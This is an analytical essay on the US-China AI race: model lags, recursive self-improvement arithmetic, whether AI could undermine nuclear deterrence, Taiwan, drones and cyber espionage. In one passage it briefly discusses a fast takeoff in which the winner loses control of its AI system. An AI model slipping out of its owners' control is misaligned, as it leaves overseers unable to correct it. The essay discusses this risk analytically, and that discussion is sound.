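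Alexander's examples leave out the countries that didn't catch up. Much of Asia and Africa industrialised many decades after Britain, and European states colonised a large part of both in the meantime. A lag of months is very different from a lag of generations, so this doesn't refute him on AI, but it means his argument depends on followers catching up quickly.

The contrast between bombs and bombers is also less clear for a particular task than for AI in general. UK AISI and CAISI gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The best American models could use 20 of the flaws, on average, to run any code they liked on the victim's machine, which is the most dangerous thing an attacker can do with such a flaw. K3 couldn't do this with any of them. K3 was slightly worse overall, but for an attacker who needed that ability, having K3 was like having no bomb,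 though he might have to wait only a few months for a model that could do it.

Dan Wang, who wrote *Breakneck* (2025), a book about China and the United States, doubts that the AI competition has an end point. The race to land people on the Moon ended when one country did it, but a country with the second-best AI model in July may have the best one by December. Stanford HAI notes that American and Chinese models have traded first place in performance rankings several times since early 2025. None of those changes visibly altered what either government could make the other do.

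The political scientist Jeffrey Ding goes further in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), arguing that inventing a general-purpose technology matters less for a country's rise than adopting it throughout the economy. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States did more to spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through its industries, partly because it trained many ordinary mechanical engineers, and it became the leading economic power. If AI follows this pattern, a country with plenty of people who can fit AI into factories and hospitals could be six months late with a model without losing much.

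Ding's argument is less reassuring for a country that is slow to adopt. Its companies can download a model in an afternoon, but training engineers and reorganising firms may take decades. The country would therefore be slow to gain a lead in adoption, or to regain one it had lost.

### Recursive self-improvement

All of this assumes that being ahead doesn't help the leader progress faster. With recursive self-improvement it could, because the leader would have better AI to do its research with.

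Suppose that capability, measured perhaps by the length of the tasks a system can complete, doubles every four months in both countries, and that the follower is always four months behind. After t months the leader's capability is 2^(t/4) and the follower's is 2^((t − 4)/4), so the leader is always twice as capable. If capability doubled every two months, the same four-month lag would make the leader four times as capable.

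Now suppose growth speeds up as capability rises. The first doubling takes four months, and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The follower goes through the same stages, still four months late.

| Months since the leader started | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 9.3 | 8 | 2.7 | 3 |
| 10.9 | 16 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
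| 12.2 | 32 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| 13.2 | 64 | 7.8 | 8.2 |

The follower never falls further behind in months, but in less than a year the leader goes from twice the follower's capability to eight times. If the pattern continued, capability would become infinite at 16 months. Something would stop the growth before then, such as a shortage of chips or electricity, or experiments that take a fixed time to run. The leader might still do a lot with its advantage before the follower reached the same limit.

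Whether growth speeds up like this depends on how much each improvement in AI helps researchers to make the next one. Suppose that a 10 per cent improvement helps them to find another 5 per cent, which helps them to find another 2.5 per cent, and so on. The gains add up to about 20 per cent and then run out. If the first 10 per cent led to another 12 per cent, and that to more than 14, the process would sustain itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model several such loops and calibrate them with existing data. They roughly calculate that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration on their own, but seem to be getting stronger.

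They also allow that AI may improve on the benchmarks used in AI research without improving as much at other valuable work. A leader could then pull far ahead in building models but gain much less in weapons or manufacturing.

Faster progress would not by itself prove that recursive self-improvement had begun. *From Grind to Grasp* (October 2026) notes that progress can accelerate in calendar time even while each advance takes more work, because more people and machines are working at once. The paper applies the term only if each system in a series helps to build a successor that can make the next comparable improvement with less work. It offers this as a definition, not as evidence that any company has met it.

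The measured gaps don't show whether self-improvement is increasing the lead. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months from 2023 to October 2025 and four months for early 2026, while UK AISI found that the lag in hacking, which was between six and ten months in 2025, had since narrowed. A wider gap could result from chip controls and limits on distillation rather than self-improvement. And as the table shows, the difference in capability could grow even if the lag in months stays steady.

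Alexander accepts that second place would be a defeat in a sudden takeoff, where AI improves itself enormously within days. He is sceptical that this will happen while computing power limits progress. If it did, he thinks the winner would have no time to check that the system still did what its owner wanted, and would probably lose control of it. He therefore complains about people who call AI an ordinary technology when someone raises its dangers, but a race that must be won when someone proposes a delay. Trump comes close to doing this, but Amodei doesn't, because he takes both the race and the danger seriously.

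A slower takeoff, over a year or two, would be harder for Alexander to dismiss, because the leader might have time to keep control. The leader might also have less reason to sell access to its best system, which it could use for its own research and weapons. Rivals would then have no outputs to distil and no weights to download, so they would have to rely on spies and on their own chips and researchers.

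## Could a rival's lead defeat nuclear deterrence?

Even if one country kept the world's best AI to itself for two years, its rivals would still have their nuclear weapons. In the bargaining example, B gained little from better odds on the battlefield while A could retaliate, but could push A's share as low as zero once it had a shield against retaliation. The military doomsday scenario therefore depends on whether AI could provide such a shield. To do so, AI would have to find and destroy the other side's weapons, block the order to fire them, or shoot them down in flight.

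### What would count as a decisive advantage?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He meant a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a more recent definition from a forthcoming work by Coates, which says that the holder can secure the outcomes it prefers "across all levers of power" and keep doing so indefinitely. Both definitions require much more than victory in a war.

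Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* proposes a narrower test, under which a state has a decisive advantage if it can disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. This test depends heavily on what counts as unacceptable. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes a decisive advantage, which would almost certainly let a state get its way, from an overwhelming one, which would let it do so while losing almost nothing. A state that could defeat any rival but would lose three cities in the process has a decisive advantage but not an overwhelming one, and the prospect of that loss might well deter it.

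Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read 2024 essay that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) summarises his view that superintelligent systems would find a rival's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals while their nuclear deterrents still worked, perhaps with a cyberweapon that wrecked their infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could overturn the nuclear balance and decide its rivals' fate. The paper lists inventions that might lead to a monopoly, including a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can't hide, a means of locating every mobile launcher, and a missile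 defence that stops any counter-attack. It doesn't estimate how likely these are. More fundamentally, it argues that superintelligence would speed up the invention of every kind of weapon, so its sole owner might overwhelm other countries as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. Unlike today's nuclear powers, however, the Aztecs had no way of destroying their attacker's cities.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

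Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined these possibilities in Foreign Affairs in 2025 and explained their reasoning at greater length in an interview with 80,000 Hours in March 2026. They regard submarines as the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines, and a modern submarine is very quiet compared with the ocean around it. Submarines sometimes collide because they fail to detect each other.

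AI might help find submarines by combining faint clues that mean little separately, such as a sound, a wake on the surface and the disturbance a steel hull causes in the local magnetic field. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) suggests that a country could also search with large numbers of satellites. Radar can reveal a moving submarine's wake in some conditions, and certain lasers can detect a submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Both would detect the submarine only occasionally, so underwater drones would have to follow it between detections.

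Winter-Levy doubts that anyone could watch the whole ocean in this way. Most underwater drones can't operate for long, and a rival could sabotage sensors near its own coast or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. He cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. But for parts of the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. It never tracked them well enough to disarm the Soviet Union.

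Faster research could also make a 20-year forecast wrong. A paper from OpenAI describes a thought experiment in which, by 2030, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. Ten years of research would then achieve what would otherwise take a hundred, and the science would be decades ahead of the US Navy's plans before the last of its twelve new Columbia-class submarines went on patrol. The scenario assumes that more research would find a way around the limits that seawater puts on sensing.

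Mobile launchers, the large lorries on which Russia and China carry some of their missiles, look easier to find. American satellites probably collect more pictures than analysts can study, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so an AI model would have plenty of examples to learn from. The model might not need to find each lorry's exact position, because an attacker could bombard the surrounding area. The defender can respond with tunnels, dummy launchers, nets over roads, and short journeys at night or under cloud. Even a country far behind in AI could do all of this. The United States has no mobile launchers, so on this point Russia and China have more to fear from an American lead than the United States has from a Chinese one.

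### Cutting the command links

If an attacker couldn't find the weapons, it might try to stop anyone from firing them. The American network for nuclear command, control and communications has more than 150 systems, including satellites that look for launches, radars, command posts and radio links. Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most plausible way for AI to threaten such a network, and the hardest to assess. The weapons are not connected to a network, as Goldstein and Salib point out, so hackers would have to attack the systems that transmit launch orders.

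James Fearon, whose bargaining model appeared earlier, wrote a chapter on this subject for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a Perry World House collection published by RAND. He argues that cutting a country's communications would disarm it only temporarily, because it would still have its weapons. The attacker would have to destroy them or bring down the government before the country restored communications.

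Some countries have also arranged to retaliate without orders from the capital. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he concludes that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if it detected that the leadership was gone. An attack that killed or cut off the Soviet leadership might therefore have triggered the retaliation it was meant to prevent.

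### Shooting the missiles down

A land-based missile takes less than half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time, a defence has to detect the launch, tell warheads from decoys, and hit objects moving at about 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. AI could improve tracking and help recognise decoys, but it would have to learn from decoy data that rivals could hide or falsify.

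Pimpale thinks nuclear deterrence has lasted mainly because it is expensive to defeat. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the side building missiles can afford to overwhelm the defence. He expects AI could do most of the design and engineering work by the mid-2030s and make military hardware ten times cheaper for the country leading in AI. If interceptors cost only $100,000, that country could build them faster than its rival could build missiles.

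His numbers don't quite support this. A tenfold saving would reduce the price of the interceptor from $10 million to $1 million, the same as the missile. To reach $100,000, it would have to become a hundred times cheaper. His evidence is the accounts of two rocket companies, where research, development and administration make up between half and 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of a tenfold saving would have to come from production, where he expects AI to replace some engineers and make components cheaper. But even a smaller saving would help the leading country, because its rival would pay more for each new silo than the leader would pay to threaten it.

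Even a perfect missile defence wouldn't stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Fearon asks why a state couldn't smuggle small nuclear devices into a country as easily as traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it fears American missile defences.

### Two hundred warheads

Suppose a country has 200 warheads and its rival has a 98 per cent chance of destroying each one, whatever happens to the others. On average, four warheads would survive. The chance that none would survive is 0.98 to the power of 200, or about 1.8 per cent.

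| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 4 | 1.8% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.97% | 0.05 | 95% |

To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying everything, the attacker must succeed against each warhead about 99.97 per cent of the time, so its failure rate has to fall from one in 50 to about one in 3,900. Even then it runs a 5 per cent risk of retaliation. By the simple arithmetic of deterrence, it should attack only if its gain would exceed a twentieth of the harm it would suffer from retaliation.

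Missile defence makes the attacker's task easier. If its rival has 200 warheads, each with a 2 per cent chance of surviving the first strike, the chance that none lands is 1.8 per cent. A defence that stops nine out of ten of those fired raises that chance to 67 per cent. An attacker could therefore gain a good deal by combining an imperfect first strike with an imperfect defence.

The calculation also assumes that each warhead's survival is independent of the others', but warheads share submarines, bases and command links. Suppose there are 20 warheads on each of ten submarines, and the attacker has a 98 per cent chance of sinking each submarine. Four warheads still survive on average, but the chance that none survives rises to 82 per cent because the attacker has to succeed only ten times instead of 200, although a single failure would leave it facing 20 warheads.

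A single command link would be a greater weakness. If no weapon could fire without it, an attacker with a 90 per cent chance of cutting it for long enough would have at least a 90 per cent chance of escaping retaliation, however well the defender had hidden its submarines. Goldstein and Salib worry about the American president's sole authority to order a launch. If drones killed the president, the order might have to wait until officials had established who was next in command.

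Shared points of failure can also ruin the attacker's plan. If there is a 5 per cent chance that decoys have fooled the software that tracks every target, the plan can't have more than a 95 per cent chance of success, even if all the attacker's weapons work perfectly. And if the software is wrong, much of the defender's arsenal may survive, not just one or two warheads.

### What the attacker would have to know

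A leader would have to rely on his advisers' estimates of these percentages. To make them, the advisers would have to know where every submarine and launcher was at the same moment, which were decoys, whether the other side had hidden any weapons, and what its commanders would do if they lost contact with the capital. They would also have to know whether their malware would work on networks they could not practise on, since a rehearsal might look like the start of a war.

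Fearon thinks AI could do little about this uncertainty, because a first strike happens once and nobody can test it. A national air traffic system is also complicated, but its operators see every day whether it works. A simulated first strike depends on its assumptions, and there are no real first strikes to check them against. Lalwani imagines officials telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty. The president would have to believe this firmly enough to launch hundreds of warheads.

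Edward Geist of RAND goes further, arguing that combining the data from all the sensors while the defender tries to deceive them may be beyond any computer. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. Fearon's argument doesn't require Geist's claim, because even if a computer solved the problem correctly, its owner might not have a good enough reason to risk several cities on the answer.

Fearon also complains that debates about AGI resemble Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. When told that engineers would disconnect a command network that an AI system could hack, someone supposes that the AI could brainwash the officers who run it. Fearon answers that if it could do that, nuclear weapons might not even be among our five biggest problems. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) object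 that a threat that is hard to imagine isn't necessarily improbable. They suggest that people wondering whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a good reason not to be certain that deterrence would survive superintelligence, but it isn't evidence that deterrence would fail.

Strategists also disagree about whether an attacker needs to destroy a rival's entire arsenal. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that stopping nine-tenths of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would make little difference if the remaining tenth got through. The US government has long held that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, a view known as damage limitation. The strike in the example, which leaves four of 200 warheads, would be a failure to most academics but a considerable success under damage limitation.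 AI seems much more likely to make a strike like that possible than one that leaves no warheads at all. Pimpale adds that more accurate missiles could carry smaller bombs, so a first strike might kill tens of thousands of people in the target country instead of millions. Leaders might then be less reluctant to order one.

### Countermeasures and their dangers

The example so far assumes that the defender does not respond. If it doubled its arsenal to 400 warheads, the chance that none would survive an attack with a 98 per cent success rate against each warhead would fall from 1.8 per cent to 0.03 per cent. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) describes how the three largest nuclear powers, the United States, China and Russia, are already working to upgrade their arsenals, including by deploying more weapons.

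A country can also disperse its forces by keeping bombers in the air and launchers on the move. If the oceans did become transparent, it could even put missile submarines in a large lake, beyond the reach of enemy ships. Fearon mentions Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. To protect its command network, it could disconnect more of the equipment from outside systems and give its crews printed codes. Little of this requires advanced AI, so a country could fall far behind and still keep its deterrent.

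The threatened state would have to act in time, however. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast that state adapts. If the advantage comes first, the state is vulnerable until it adapts. Rivals would see a missile shield or a network of ocean sensors being built and would probably have years to respond. But they might not notice if the leader used better AI to analyse satellite images and intercepted signals it already had. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a fast takeoff could change their conclusions, although the leader's armed forces would still need time to test a plan and its politicians would have to approve it.

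Many countermeasures make an accidental war more likely. Letting more officers order a launch makes a government harder to paralyse by killing its leaders, but it also means more people can start a war by mistake. If submarines exchange fewer messages with headquarters, an enemy has less to intercept, but a crew that has misunderstood the situation may not be corrected. Governments may also put AI into their own warning systems to save time. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) warns that this could increase the risk of false alarms and missed attacks.

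The most extreme countermeasure is automatic retaliation. Goldstein and Salib describe a system that would launch a country's arsenal unless someone entered a code at regular intervals. They also imagine a weak state threatening to detonate a hidden stockpile on the spot, hoping that fear of a nuclear winter would protect it. No missile defence could stop such a detonation. These threats might deter an attacker who could get round every other defence, but a lost code or a faulty sensor could kill millions of people when nobody had attacked.

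### Goldstein and Salib's dilemma

Goldstein and Salib present a dilemma. If AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the country that wins the race will not rule the world, although the loser may have less power to intervene abroad. If AGI threatens deterrence, everyone is in danger whoever wins, because nuclear states will take desperate measures to preserve it. If those measures fail, fear of retaliation will no longer prevent war. They conclude that governments should worry less about who gets AGI first and more about how it will affect deterrence.

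The first half is a strong answer to Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy. The United States can't safely invade North Korea and hasn't been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons. The United States would have the same problem if AI made it much richer, and so would China if it overtook the United States. Fearon compares the contest of resolve between nuclear states to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally can't bid.

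The second half of the dilemma is less convincing as a reason not to race. If deterrence fails, both sides are in danger, but the country behind could lose its independence, while the country ahead mainly has to fear an accident or a desperate rival. A government that was sure deterrence would fail could reasonably want to be ahead when it did. But Goldstein and Salib show that being ahead would not make that government safe, because a threatened rival might install a dead hand years before the leader could disarm that rival.

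The dilemma also leaves out the possibility that AI weakens both sides' confidence in deterrence without destroying deterrence itself.

### Believing that an arsenal is vulnerable

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, argues that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for deterrence than how fast it arrives or what it can do. In the bargaining example, suppose B announces that its AI can now disarm A. If both governments believe this, B can demand more and A will concede it, even if the claim is false. Pimpale expects that a country that seemed able to disarm its rivals would have enormous leverage without firing anything.

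If B believes the claim and A doesn't, B may make a demand that A refuses. B must then back down or try a plan it has never tested. If A believes the claim and B doesn't, A may concede something B would never have fought for. A might also prepare to launch at the first sign of an attack, to avoid losing its weapons on the ground. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a first strike could make states quick to launch even if the fear was unjustified.

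B can't easily prove its claim without showing A which weakness to repair, but A would also find the claim hard to disprove. A breakthrough in AI would not leave the kind of physical evidence that a nuclear test does. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, aircraft with paper filters collected radioactive particles from the explosion. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that some senior American officials still refused to believe it.

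A may still deter B after A's own officials have become pessimistic, because deterrence depends on B's fear that some of A's weapons will survive. If B thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing several cities, it will probably not attack over a trade dispute or an island, whatever A believes about its own submarines. A would therefore be conceding more than it had to if it gave up its interests because its arsenal was no longer certain to survive.

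Governments may not reason so calmly. Delaney's personal estimate is that there is about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. He thinks the same reasoning would apply if the countries changed places. Patell and Guest report that Coates considers even sole possession of such a system unlikely to give a decisive strategic advantage. If both are right, China would probably fear a loss of power that was unlikely to happen, and it might turn to sabotage or a preventive attack to stop it.

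Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, mentions a possible safeguard, a superintelligence unwilling to help its country disempower others. This would reassure the Chinese government only if it believed that the system really would refuse and that the Americans could not retrain it once they were far enough ahead.

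## If deterrence holds, what could the country behind still lose?

Goldstein and Salib conclude that if deterrence survives, a United States that lost the race to AGI could still defend its own territory but would lose "the power to police the globe". It could no longer count on winning wars far from home, so it could no longer prevent them by promising to fight.

Nuclear threats would not make up for this, because nobody believes them when little is at stake. Suppose a country would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, and values its own independence at 1,000, an ally's independence at 50 and a reef in the South China Sea at 1. In a dispute over any of these, it can give way or resist and run some risk of nuclear war. The highest risk worth running is the thing's value divided by 1,000, which is almost any risk for its own independence, 5 per cent for the ally and 0.1 per cent for the reef. Its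 rival can make the same calculation, and so would doubt a nuclear threat over the reef. Goldstein and Salib give the example of the invasion of Ukraine, when the United States could not credibly threaten Russia with a nuclear strike because Americans did not have enough at stake to risk a Russian strike on themselves.

In disputes like these, a country relies on its conventional forces, and a rival with better AI might defeat them. Goldstein and Salib expect a country with AGI to start more proxy wars, fighting a rival's friends instead of the rival. All-out nuclear war would not necessarily become much more likely, as long as that country left nuclear states alone.

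They add that the side with the stronger conventional forces can generally expect to win a proxy war. This is too simple, since the United States lost in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite having much stronger forces than its opponents. Their conclusion about territory also covers only countries with nuclear weapons of their own. Japan and Taiwan have none, so if the United States lost its military reach, they might lose territory as well as influence.

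Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the fullest case that losses of this kind would be grave. It describes two futures. In the good one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the bad one, they are only a few months ahead, and China shifts the balance of power by adopting its slightly worse models faster. So Anthropic thinks China could do this damage without overtaking America in models. It fears that America will miss its chance to build a large lead and will fall behind in adoption.

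### Regional wars

To win a regional war with a better AI model, a country would have to complete the same steps as for Amodei's drones, from design to delivery, before its enemy found a countermeasure. The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence on design and production.

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation using AI raises a drone's chance of striking its target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The drone no longer needs a skilled pilot or a steady radio link, which the enemy can jam. Ukrainian forces expect it to land within a reasonable distance of the target, not on a particular point.

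But Ukraine had very few of these drones. According to Breaking Defense (2025), Ukraine had bought about 10,000, which was half a per cent of its drone purchases and perhaps one month's losses. If ordinary drones hit 15 per cent of the time and AI-guided ones 75 per cent, that share would raise the average hit rate only to 15.3 per cent. Ukraine hoped that half the drones it bought in 2025 would have AI guidance, which would raise the average to 45 per cent. The same software could make almost no difference to the war or triple the number of hits, depending on how many AI-guided drones the factories delivered.

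The AI in these drones is also modest. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard lists its functions as tracking, assisted navigation and guidance in the last part of the flight. The outlet's *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* notes that the drones could not yet hit moving lorries. A country doesn't need the world's best general-purpose model for any of these functions, so the Ukrainian results are weak evidence about what a lead in frontier models would do.

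Anthropic expects frontier models to matter much more. It points out that the Chinese army is already buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and claims that a government could field a new model's military abilities "in weeks, not years". Jeffrey Ding disputes this in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter ChinAI. He notes that Anthropic's evidence for "weeks" is a discussion of how quickly the two sides in Ukraine develop and test equipment, and he thinks people have exaggerated what AI has done for drones there. Electricity took decades to change armies, and it did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons.

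Both could be partly right. An army that already has 100,000 drones with suitable computers on board can load better software onto them in weeks, but designing and building the drones, or retraining the units that will use them, takes longer. Ding's history is also a poor guide to a world in which AI does much of the engineering, a possibility he spends little time on.

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) advises the American armed forces to use AI for mass, deception, decentralised command and resistance to hacking. Its argument for mass, summarised in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, uses the Lanchester square law, which treats a force's strength as the quality of its weapons multiplied by the square of their number. The number is squared because a larger force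 has more weapons firing and also gives the enemy more targets.

In the example, 300 superb autonomous fighters meet 950 cheap ones. If each superb fighter is nine times as lethal as a cheap one, the superb side has a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000. The cheap side has a strength of 950², or 902,500, so it wins with about 300 aircraft left. The side with more aircraft needn't be richer, either. China's crewed J-20 might cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter, so the price of 300 J-20s would buy about 1,400 robotic fighters.

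If this is right, AI may mainly reward countries that can build cheap robots in large numbers. China already dominates the drone market, according to an Epoch Times article by Petr Svab based on interviews with ten experts. An American lead in models would not cancel that advantage, but falling behind would add to it. However, the square law assumes that every aircraft can reach the battle and fire at any enemy, which is doubtful for cheap, short-range drones.

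According to the RAND report, AI is also likely to help the side that is hiding. Software could direct decoys, broadcast fake radio traffic and time troop movements for when no satellite is overhead. A country behind in AI could do some of this too, so a rival with better targeting would not necessarily find more real targets.

The United States may lose some of its reach even if it stays ahead. Scharre (2026) argues that affordable drones and AI are spreading to smaller states and armed groups, which can now strike at the American rear, and that the war with Iran was America's first experience of this. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in that war, using AI to help combine intelligence, rank targets and plan strikes. This shows that an army can use AI on a large scale, but not how many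 targets it would have missed without it. A country with the best models could use them heavily and still find a much weaker enemy harder to fight than before. China's progress may therefore not explain all of the reach that America loses in the next decade.

### Taiwan and extended deterrence

Extended deterrence means deterring attacks on allies instead of on one's own territory. In the example at the start of this section, a country would accept no more than a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war to defend an ally, so its nuclear threat on the ally's behalf is not very convincing. It doesn't need that threat while its conventional forces can defeat an invasion, but it would have to rely on it if a rival's AI made those forces ineffective.

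Taiwan is the hardest case. The United States has no treaty that obliges it to defend the island, but China has to allow for the possibility that it would. To cause an invasion, a Chinese lead in AI would have to improve China's odds meaningfully, perhaps by helping its missiles find American ships. Chinese commanders, who have not fought a major war since 1979, would have to notice the improvement and trust it. China's leaders would then have to decide that the better odds justified the casualties, the sanctions and the danger of nuclear war.

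American intelligence agencies do not think China's leaders are close to such a decision. Their annual report of March 2026 found that China did not plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no fixed timetable for unification. It also said that Chinese officials recognize that an amphibious invasion "would be extremely challenging" and would "carry a high risk of failure", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026). A few months earlier, the Pentagon had said that China was preparing to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027, according to Reuters' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026). The two assessments are compatible because armies often prepare for wars their governments do not plan to start.

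The difficulties are largely physical. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, and an invader would have to carry an army across it, land on a small number of suitable beaches and keep the troops supplied for weeks. AI could help with scheduling, but it can't replace ships. Cheap drones might even help Taiwan more than China, because a fleet in open water has no cover. Ukraine has almost no navy, yet it drove Russian warships out of the western Black Sea with missiles and naval drones. But American forces would have to bring most of their equipment across the Pacific, so short-range drones would be useful to them only if placed on or near Taiwan before the war.

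Sceptics reply that nobody has shown that a difference of a few months between models affects a decision to invade. Bauschard complains that Amodei goes straight from a Chinese lead to the military domination of democracies, which debating coaches would call "an incomplete link chain". I think the sceptics are right about a lead of a few months. An effect might exist undetected, because governments rarely publish their reasons for going to war or staying at peace, but people who predict an invasion ought to explain how the lead would cause it. The sceptics' argument is weaker for a lead of two years. Anthropic believes that an American advantage that large would be "a powerful deterrent to aggression", and if so, a Chinese advantage that large might remove a deterrent, though nobody can test either claim yet.

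Taiwan could also lose without being invaded. Reuters reports that China would prefer to gain control of the island without force. In Fearon's bargaining model, a weaker side gives up more in a settlement when its chances in a war get worse. If Taiwanese voters came to believe that American forces would lose, they might accept terms from Beijing that they would reject today. Japan and South Korea might draw closer to China for the same reason, or build nuclear weapons. These reactions could come long before any army had shown what AI could do. An AI race could also be dangerous while neither side has a decisive lead. Rendall and colleagues expect it to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

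### Hacking and espionage

Nuclear weapons have never stopped countries from hacking each other. A single attack usually does too little damage to justify even a conventional war, and the victim may not discover it for months.

Hacking needs little preparation, and even a short lead helps because an attacker can use a software flaw only until someone fixes it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a model called Mythos Preview to selected partners. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security flaws in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have had first use of it and could have broken further into critical American infrastructure. Attackers might also have used the Firefox flaws before anyone fixed them.

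Ding has doubts about this as well. Chinese law requires companies to report some software flaws to the government, but it doesn't clearly cover AI developers, and one study he cites questions whether the ministry in charge could handle all the reports. Chinese researchers also continue to disclose flaws so that others can fix them. These are reasons to doubt that the government would automatically receive every flaw a Chinese model found, but they are less reassuring if the government considers a model important enough to ask for it.

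Ding is also not convinced that AI will help attackers more than defenders. The RAND report is cautiously hopeful about defense. Today an attacker needs only one flaw among millions of lines of code, while the defender has to protect all of them. If AI could write software with far fewer flaws, the defender would gain more. But companies will also use AI to guard their networks, and an attacker who took control of that AI would have access to everything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the balance as an open question, because a tool that finds flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker.

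The harm would probably depend on how quickly each victim's software is updated. Firefox updates itself on most people's computers within days, so its users benefit quickly when a model finds a flaw. A water company may run equipment for 20 years on software that nobody updates. If China and the United States both had excellent models, browsers might become much safer while water companies became easier to attack. A national lead of a few months wouldn't help the water company unless it used the time to replace its equipment.

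To gain anything from breaking into a network, an attacker must also steal information that changes a decision or do damage that the victim can't quickly repair. Most state hacking looks more like spying than like war. In the published round table *Cyber Conflict as an Intelligence Contest*, scholars agree that computers allow spying on a scale never seen before, but disagree about whether the scale changes the nature of spying. Michael Warner, Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett think it does. If they are right, the country behind could lose more than secrets, because AI would increase the scale again. A government could have copies of a model working on thousands of networks at once without training thousands of hackers.

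In Anthropic's bad scenario, Chinese military hackers gain access to infrastructure in most countries and can disrupt it, even though American models are still slightly better than Chinese ones. A small lead would not protect Americans from this danger, and falling slightly behind might not make it much worse. The gap would matter more if one country had a model that could break into most systems and the other had nothing that could find the same flaws.

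### Standards and other countries' infrastructure

China could also gain influence without attacking anyone. Anthropic imagines Huawei and Alibaba data centres spreading through poorer countries, offering second-best but cheap models and giving the Chinese leadership "significant influence over those markets". In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre also worry that China is offering subsidised, "good enough" systems to much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. American investment goes mainly to rich countries, they argue, because the United States lets companies decide where to invest.

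A country can gain influence this way without leading at the frontier. The data centres Anthropic imagines use older chips and run inferior models, but they succeed because they are cheap and customers can run the models on their own premises. The United States could therefore keep the best models and still lose these customers.

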